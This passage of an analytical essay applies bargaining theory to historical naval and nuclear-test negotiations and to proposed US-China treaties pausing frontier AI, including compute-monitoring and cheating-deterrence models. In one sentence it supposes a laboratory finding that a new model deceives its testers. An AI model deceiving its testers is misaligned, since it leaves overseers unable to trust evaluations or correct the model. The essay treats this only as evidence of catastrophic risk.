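The Washington treaty had left cruisers, destroyers and submarines unlimited, and the naval powers met in London in January 1930 to negotiate limits on them. This time the British hosts did the codebreaking, and their file on the conference contains 397 messages. They read almost all the Japanese codes but only parts of the American ones, and the French and Italians often sent important papers by courier.

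Japan again wanted 70% and the United States again offered 60%. The American delegation was especially firm about heavy cruisers, which carried eight-inch guns. Webster prints two Japanese telegrams that appear to show Japan's firm position softening. On February 8, a senior official at the navy ministry in Tokyo called the American offer an insult and advised that Japan should steer the conference towards failure if Britain and the United States conceded nothing. On March 14, the delegates told the foreign minister that they could probably get no more, that the Americans had nearly accepted 70% overall, and that Japan would suffer if it caused a breakdown. They asked him for instructions.

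The two telegrams came from different parts of a divided government, so they don't show a single government changing its position. Rear Admiral Hori Teikichi, who wrote the first, favoured naval limits. In his commentary, the historian Peter Mauch suggests that Hori's side needed American concessions to overcome admirals who wanted 70% or nothing. Even a secret telegram to a government's own delegation can therefore be an attempt to influence an argument at home. The second telegram was not purely a report either, since those who sent it wanted permission to sign.

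The compromise, which the delegations had reached on March 13, gave each side a figure it could defend. Japan accepted 60% in heavy cruisers but received 70% in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. The United States also agreed to delay building three of its 18 heavy cruisers, so Japan would have almost 70% in that class while the treaty lasted. Japan's ratio across all the smaller warships was 69.75%.

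Robert Craigie, Britain's chief negotiator, devised the solution and secretly suggested that the Japanese delegates fall back on it if they deadlocked with the Americans. According to Ferris, he drew on his knowledge of the issues and on the intercepted telegrams. The telegrams showed that politicians in Tokyo had told the civilian delegates to make the best settlement they could, and had promised to make the admirals accept it. Craigie therefore resembled the mediators in Fey and Ramsay's work whose outside information lets them do more than carry messages. But he was hardly neutral, since Britain also wanted to limit both rivals' fleets.

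Reading Japanese telegrams gave the Americans a reason to stand firm at Washington. In London it made the British more willing to compromise, because the telegrams confirmed that the Japanese delegates had told the truth about the opposition they faced at home. A delegate can easily invent a claim that his admirals will never accept a proposal, and most negotiators have no way to check it.

The codebreakers were sometimes too slow to help. They read the second telegram in five days, but the first took five weeks and became readable only the day after the compromise. Ferris thinks that reading it earlier would have worried the British government and might have changed its actions. As it was, the Foreign Office feared that the Japanese navy would wreck the deal, and the British and American ambassadors in Tokyo urged the foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, to support it, which he already did.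 Ferris concludes that the two governments would have done much the same without the intelligence, and that their pressure only reinforced Japanese decisions.

The Japanese cabinet accepted on April 1, and the powers signed three weeks later. The navy's general staff then accused the government of usurping its authority over the armed forces. In 1931, Yardley published a book about his work, and the Japanese public learned that the Americans had read the Japanese government's telegrams ten years earlier. Ferris argues that the revelation discredited the Washington treaty and raised doubts about the competence and patriotism of the liberals who had negotiated with the West. By reading Japan's instructions to win a better ratio, the Americans may therefore have made the agreement harder to sustain.

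### The test-ban talks

In the nuclear test ban talks, the main unsettled term was the number of inspections, as in the inspections treaty used in the earlier sections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating in Geneva in October 1958. Distant instruments could detect most explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government saw such visits as spying.

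| | American demand (inspections per year) | Soviet offer (inspections per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The American figure fell partly because earthquake research showed that fewer Soviet tremors would look suspicious than experts had feared. In the model's terms, better seismology lowered the demanding state's limit. The Soviet offer changed for different reasons. The Soviet government withdrew its offer of inspections in November 1961, soon after resuming testing, and offered them again after the Cuban missile crisis.

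That second offer rested on a misunderstanding. On December 19, 1962, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He said that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister in October that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied on December 28 that the only numbers Dean remembered mentioning were eight to ten. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also discussed low numbers with a Soviet scientist, which may have strengthened the impression that the Americans would accept about three.

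Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited him in April 1963, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections by saying this would secure a treaty, and that the American demand for eight had made him look foolish. If his account is accurate, the Soviet limit of three existed only because he had misjudged the American limit, and his colleagues, who disliked the concession, had less reason to offer even three once they learned that the Americans wanted more. Khrushchev also had a motive to exaggerate, since a leader who has already been humiliated can more easily refuse to concede again.

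Kennedy publicly lowered the American demand to seven inspections in February 1963, but his private fallback appears to have been six. With an American minimum of six and a Soviet maximum of three, no number was acceptable to both governments, and splitting the difference would have satisfied neither.

Both figures are open to doubt. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty, and some senators already thought seven inspections too few. His six may therefore have been a guess at what the Senate would accept rather than the number he thought necessary to deter cheating. The British government would have accepted fewer. Nobody tested whether Khrushchev, in the first weeks of 1963 when he still thought a treaty was close, could have persuaded his colleagues to accept a fourth or fifth inspection.

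Agreeing on the number of inspections would not have settled the matter, because the governments also disagreed about how large an area each team could search, who would choose the sites, and how many automatic seismic stations would stand on Soviet soil. Seven inspections of small areas might have revealed less than three thorough ones. If the sides had traded these terms against the number of inspections, a bargaining zone for a complete ban might have existed briefly in theory. But the Soviet leadership and the American Senate would probably never have approved the same treaty during these talks.

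The governments eventually left underground tests, which had caused the dispute, out of the ban. The treaty they signed on August 5, 1963, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. Each side could detect most violations from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors.

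In the earlier notation, a treaty with *x* inspections is worth *t* + *x* to the demanding state and *T* − *x* to the host, and failure is worth 0 to both. For a complete ban, *t* might be −6, because of the danger of secret underground tests, and *T* might be 3. The demanding state needs at least six inspections, and the host accepts at most three. For a partial ban, *t* and *T* might both be 2, so each side gains 2 with no inspections.

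Narrowing the treaty therefore removed the disputed term and created a bargaining zone, but it also gave up much of what a complete ban was meant to achieve. Both countries kept developing new warheads through underground tests. Allowing these tests helped the treaty in the United States, because generals who would have opposed a complete ban could accept one that let them keep testing.

The United States had proposed bans limited to the atmosphere or to easily monitored tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but the Soviet Union rejected them each time, so removing inspections from the bargain wasn't enough by itself. By the summer of 1963, both countries had completed large series of atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev was quarreling openly with China. He announced on July 2 that he would accept a partial ban, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text within ten days of meeting. The earlier refusals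 may mean that no bargaining zone for a partial ban existed before then, or that the Soviet government was holding out for a complete ban without inspectors.

### From an instruction to a limit

Instructions can change quickly. On November 19, 1921, nine days before it listed its fallbacks, the Japanese government sent its delegation three versions of a plan, with ratios from 75% down to 70%. A historian who found only that telegram would put Japan's limit at 70% and conclude that Hughes's 60% left no bargaining zone. The government may have hidden its real limit from its delegation, or it may not have had one yet. According to Markle, it had set no guidelines on the ratio before the conference opened, and it then worked out much of its policy while exchanging telegrams with Kato.

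Delegates already know many of their government's views, so there may be no telegram to intercept, and the gap in the record is easy to misread. Markle infers that the demand for 70% came from the delegation rather than Tokyo, because the first decrypt to mention it went from Washington to Tokyo. But Mauch describes 70% as a long-standing aim of the Japanese navy, and Kato told Hughes that experts in Tokyo had worked it out some time before.

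Even a clear fallback position does not establish the least a government would accept. The telegram of November 28 shows that Japan was prepared to consider 60%, but not that it would have refused 55%. On December 1, Kato warned his government that if the conference failed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than 60% and would be worse than anything under discussion. If the cabinet agreed with him, Japan's true limit was lower than any number in its instructions. The American limit is even harder to determine. Hughes called 60% essential when asking his ambassador to influence the Japanese government, so he may have used the word as a bargaining tactic.

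Public reports could be misleading too. In December 1921, Papers Past's *Disarmament* described Japan's acceptance of the ratio as unconditional, although Kato treated the freeze as a condition in his telegrams. British officials burned their comments on the London decrypts, so historians can read what the codebreakers found but often can't tell who saw it or how they interpreted it. People also write differently when they suspect their messages are being read. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, warned an American delegate in 1930 not to put anything important in State Department codes.

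The negotiations with good records are not a random sample. A host government can intercept telegrams more easily than a guest, and telegrams reveal more about a delegation that must consult its capital than about one with wide discretion. Some records survive by luck or official caution. In 1933 the American government confiscated a manuscript containing Yardley's decrypts, which it declassified only in 1979, according to Nguyen (2016), *Manuscript for "Japanese Diplomatic Secrets 1921-22"*. All three negotiations in this section also ended in some kind of treaty, so they can show how a particular bargain came about, but not how often rivals fail to reach one that both would have accepted.

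Later events also affect how people read the same record. In his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), Ernest May recalls that commentators in the 1920s praised Hughes's boldness, while those of the 1930s, watching Japan rearm, saw the conference as wishful thinking. Japan's later conduct does not show what it would have accepted in 1921, because its limit then depended on what it expected from a naval race, and the men who set that limit had mostly lost power by the time Japan abandoned the treaty.

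## Limits on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. A government negotiating over it would compare a treaty with the race it expects without one, as the naval powers did in 1921. Those powers knew roughly what a battleship could do, but nobody has seen the outcome of a race to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Each government's bargaining limit would therefore depend on forecasts that it can't test.

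### Proposals for a verified pause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Members would cap the computation used to train a model and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. People could keep using today's AI.

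In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a similar plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a treaty called Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. Gan (2026) summarises the terms in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the treaty.

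According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, research on aligning and controlling AI would continue under Plan A, and the group sees drawbacks in a complete and permanent pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers believe people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Semafor describes critics who want faster development and dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A government that agreed with these critics would fear a race less, so it would demand better terms before signing an agreement.

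### What sets a government's limit

Four considerations do most to determine whether a government would accept a pause or a cap on computing power:

| Consideration | Effect on the government's limit | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead | The better it expects to do in a race, the better the terms it needs | Each side knows its own secret progress, but neither knows how a race would end |
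| Risk of catastrophe | A higher risk usually makes having no agreement worse | Neither side, though each may have private test results |
| Cost of monitoring | A higher cost makes it accept less monitoring | Mostly private |
| Trust in detection | Less trust makes it demand more monitoring, or refuse | The monitor knows its own intelligence sources, and the host knows what it could hide |

The risk of catastrophe is a fact about the technology, so both governments are estimating the same thing from different evidence. If one government's laboratory finds that a new model deceives its testers, both governments have reason to fear a race more. The values they place on an agreement are therefore interdependent, as they are when military strength is secret. The first government might want to share the result, because a frightened rival is more likely to sign. But the rival may doubt the claim,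 since a government that only wanted its rival to slow down would say the same thing.

Trust in detection depends partly on equipment. In *Part III* of a series on hardware for AI agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip had been doing. Governments might fear a hidden flaw in a rival's design. Some people suspect, for example, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together, or that each could supply one of two processors whose outputs must match.

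They also suggest closely examining one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If examination always reveals tampering, this would expose a batch of 1,000 compromised chips 63% of the time, but a batch of 100 only about 10% of the time. Random checks therefore work better against a secret data centre than against the theft of a single model.

A government may not know its own limit, because its agencies disagree about all of this. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that within one government, military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders use different models of the uncertainty. In the United States, companies rather than the government build the most advanced systems, so officials may not be sure how far ahead their own country is.

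### Why a pause may have a closing date

Gan combines several of these considerations in a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries. This source shrinks as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. They share control equally if both pause or both race. The table shows what a country receives before paying for monitoring:

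| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, but could gain another 0.7 by cheating successfully. Monitoring has an intensity, *m*, which is the average number of times per month that it would reveal cheating. If the other country has *w* months to respond, it discovers the cheating in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). It then restarts its own programme, and the cheater receives only the 1.0 from a race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

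e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or m ≥ 0.383/w.

With 12 months to respond, *m* must be at least 0.032. Monitoring at this level has only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time, but that is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

Each country gains 1.5 from the pause and loses 27 per unit of monitoring intensity, so it will accept an intensity of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. The bargaining zone at the start of the pause therefore runs from 0.032 to 0.056.

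Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example. A follower that starts cheating later has more of it and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. The leader then has less time to respond, and deterrence takes more monitoring:

| Month of the pause | Months to respond | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff after paying for it | Does a zone exist? |
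|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The bargaining zone closes at month 18.9, when the response time falls to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but its burden on each country would outweigh the value of the pause.

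This date follows from the example's assumptions and is not a forecast. Gan says he had no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and his monitoring cost is also illustrative. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Halving the monitoring cost keeps the zone open until month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, while doubling it means no zone ever exists. If computing power doubles every three months, the zone closes at month 10.9. It stays open until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same verified safety research. By the same logic, a treaty that stopped both countries from adding computing power would keep the zone from shrinking, but inspectors would then have to verify that limit too.

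The model also makes the debatable assumption that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as a cheating follower overtakes it. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that keeps to the full pause and then restarts still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore a serious threat only if the follower can use its temporary lead.

Some of the other assumptions make a pause look easier than it would be. One is that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Another is that it costs only resources, which leaves out the transparency–security trade-off. Governments might also want more monitoring than the minimum needed to deter cheating, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains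 from the pause.

### When the cost of monitoring is secret

In Gan's model, the countries know each other's monitoring costs. The following calculations, which are not in his paper, drop that assumption but keep his other numbers. Suppose each country knows only its own cost per unit, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 13.5 to 54, half to twice Gan's figure. At the start of the pause, a country can afford the necessary monitoring if its cost is no more than 47. The chance of this is (47 − 13.5)/40.5, or 83%, so the chance that both countries can afford it is 83% squared, or 68%.

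| Month of the pause | Highest affordable cost | Chance of a zone if each pays its own cost | Chance of a zone if one can pay the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.0 | 68% | 94% |
| 12 | 33.7 | 25% | 50% |
| 18 | 27.8 | 12.5% | 25% |

Two countries can reach an agreement even if their costs are secret, as long as a bargaining zone exists. Both want the least monitoring that deters cheating, and that amount doesn't depend on either country's costs. Either country, or a mediator, can propose this amount and expect an honest yes or no from each side, as with a number of inspections fixed in advance.

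If a country with low costs can compensate one with high costs, more agreements become possible (last column). But each country then has a reason to exaggerate its costs, as in the inspections treaty. At month 12, the least the leader would accept from the follower and the most the follower would pay are both spread evenly from about −0.9 to 0.9, where a negative number means the leader pays. This is the uniform example from the inspections treaty in different units, so even the best procedure would again miss many feasible agreements.

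Such a dispute can prevent even an agreement that needed no payment. Suppose both countries have a cost of 30 at month 12. If each pays for its own monitoring, each gains 0.17. But if the leader can make a final demand, it does best on average by asking the follower for 0.37, because the follower's cost might be much lower than 30. Paying that much would leave the follower worse off than having no agreement, so it refuses.

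A secret desire for control is more dangerous than a secret cost. Suppose control is worth 6 to the follower, but the leader thinks it is worth 4. Deterring the follower at the start of the pause takes monitoring of 0.048, not the 0.032 the leader would expect. If the leader proposes 0.032, the follower can sign and then cheat. A leader that knew the true value could ask for more monitoring, but the bargaining zone would close shortly before month 6.

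### Is racing worse than restraint?

In Gan's example, a country would most like to advance while its rival stays paused. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that governments should prefer mutual restraint to racing if superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of a race believe. Those supporters assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this.

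Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and argue that they make a race extremely dangerous, because a country would have to avoid three dangers to win. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. If a system could defeat a great power's armed forces, losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it. Even if its builders kept control, the people in charge of it could gain enough power to end democracy at home.

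They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country races only if it expects the other to race. Gan's example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would cheat if it could get away with it. Which dilemma applies can depend on the risk of catastrophe a country faces if it advances alone. At a 20% risk, advancing alone undetected is worth 3.2 to the country, compared with 2.5 for a mutual pause. Gan's formula implies that at a risk above 34%, advancing alone would be worth less than 2.5, even undetected. The countries would then need monitoring only to reassure each other.

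Aarne and Petrie use a simpler calculation, in which cooperation is worth 1 and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a country gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is at least 74% (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 ≈ 1). They also say that cheating is never worthwhile if the risk is greater than 1 divided by the value of winning, or 67% here. But their inequality puts this threshold at 1 minus that figure, or 33%, so in this example cooperation is stable over a wider range of risks than they claim.

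The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* applies only to people who accept the racers' assumptions. A government that expects AI to improve its armed forces gradually has less reason to race for superintelligence, but also less reason to fear a rival's project. Governments may also be poorly informed, or care about more than survival. Leaders who expect to control the technology may not see a concentration of power as a loss.

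Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have few links to the rest of the economy. In Gan's model, by contrast, capability research uses the same chips as services for customers. If real projects work this way, inspecting them would raise the same problems as inspecting drones and cyber weapons.

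Greater danger can make restraint less attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that compete over a dangerous technology. If stopping removes the risk, a higher risk always shortens the race. But if the risk remains after the firms stop, a higher level of risk can prolong the race, because firms that may not survive anyway have little to protect. In that case, the firms are restrained by how quickly the risk grows as they advance.

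Gan finds a related problem when he replaces his illustrative risks with those from his simulation, which are 80% for a race and 2.3% for a full pause. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then prefer to stay paused rather than restart such a dangerous race. No amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows this. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough that the threat to restart it becomes believable, and the zone stays open until month 10.4. In a version where a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the zone closes at month 0.1.

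### Learning who is ahead

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how states trade safety for speed when racing to use a dangerous military technology. It compares cases in which the states' capabilities are unknown, private or public. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close have more reason to sacrifice safety.

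Inspectors who count chips would reveal some of this information. If they found that the rivals were nearly equal and the treaty then collapsed, the race could be more dangerous than it would have been without the inspections. A close race would also make a pause harder to sustain. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for a bargaining zone to exist at the baseline monitoring cost.

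A clear lead can also make agreement harder. If the leader expects to win 55% of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from pausing and has more reason to cheat. The zone then closes at month 10.8, or at month 2.9 if the leader's expected share is 60%. *The IAEA Solution* examines a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological dominance is very valuable, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range.

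In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states decide how much safety to sacrifice, not whether to sign a treaty. The results therefore show how information can change what states expect to happen without an agreement, but not whether a bargaining zone exists. A state can also choose what to reveal. It might hide a large lead to avoid alarming its rival, or exaggerate a small one to discourage competition.

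### Promising not to use a lead

A rival's limit also depends on what it thinks the winner of an AI race would do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They mainly want to reduce the risk that a frightened rival would start a war to stop American AI development.

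One option is a public pledge that would damage the country's reputation if broken. The government could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide their models, or try to make an attack technically difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest consider some of these options highly speculative.

They identify two general problems. A penalty that seems large today might mean little to a country that had gained overwhelming power. The leaders who make a promise may also be replaced or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

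Patell and Guest think that a rival's doubts could make reassurance easier. Suppose a rival would go to war if it saw more than an 8% chance that the United States would destroy it as a state. It sees a 50% chance that AI could provide the necessary power, a 50% chance that the United States would get that power first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival, which makes the overall chance 10%. A pledge that lowers the last estimate to 30% reduces the overall chance to 7.5% and prevents the war. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain this power, the same pledge would only lower the overall chance from 40% to 30%, still above the 8% threshold.

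Patell and Guest don't claim that restraint is the best strategy, and they doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A successful promise could even weaken a pause. In Gan's example, the follower deters the leader from cheating by threatening to restart the race. Restarting is worth 1.0 to the follower, and waiting is worth 0.6. If an American promise raised the value of waiting to 1.1, the follower would no longer restart. The leader could then cheat safely, and would gain from it unless keeping the promise also reduced that gain by more than 0.7.

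### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have discussed much smaller steps than a pause. In November 2024, they reached an agreement on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on it with an official dialogue on military AI.

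Chinese and US officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

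Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports a speech that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. He said the governments wanted to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

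The meeting produced no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had moved to tighten its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

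These contacts reveal little about how far either government would go in accepting a pause or a computing cap, because none of the announced measures would restrict development. A dialogue and an incident channel don't require either side to admit inspectors or give up computer chips. Agreeing to them showed only that both governments prefer them to nothing. A government that would never accept a pause could have agreed as easily as one that hoped for a pause.

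The Shenzhen understanding is even weaker evidence. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Bessent said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". China's official news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, which is broader but less specific. A government planning to build autonomous weapons could make either promise, since outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a person had approved an attack.

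Trump also said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Taken literally, this rules out anything like Plan A. But a president who might accept a treaty on good terms could say the same to satisfy voters or to make China offer more. In the same week, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to be careful".

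The chip restrictions are better evidence, because they cost American companies sales and risk retaliation. They suggest that Washington values its lead highly, but not that it would refuse a pause. In Gan's simulation, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. This would give the leader more time to respond to cheating, so a government that wanted an enforceable pause might restrict chips too. Washington's policy is also mixed, since it still licenses some sales of advanced chips. An economist quoted in The Straits Times attributes the latest restrictions to divisions within the administration, so they may reflect the views of some officials more than a settled American limit.

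China's limit is no easier to infer. It can support dialogue without giving up much, and it has an obvious interest in slowing the export restrictions, whatever it thinks of a pause. If Chinese leaders believe they are behind, they may oppose a freeze that would keep them there, as the Soviet Union may have opposed one in 1964. But if they expect the restrictions to widen the gap, they may prefer a freeze now. A detailed offer, such as a list of data centres that China would open to inspectors, would be much better evidence of its limit. None of the reports on the 2026 meetings mentions such an offer from either side.
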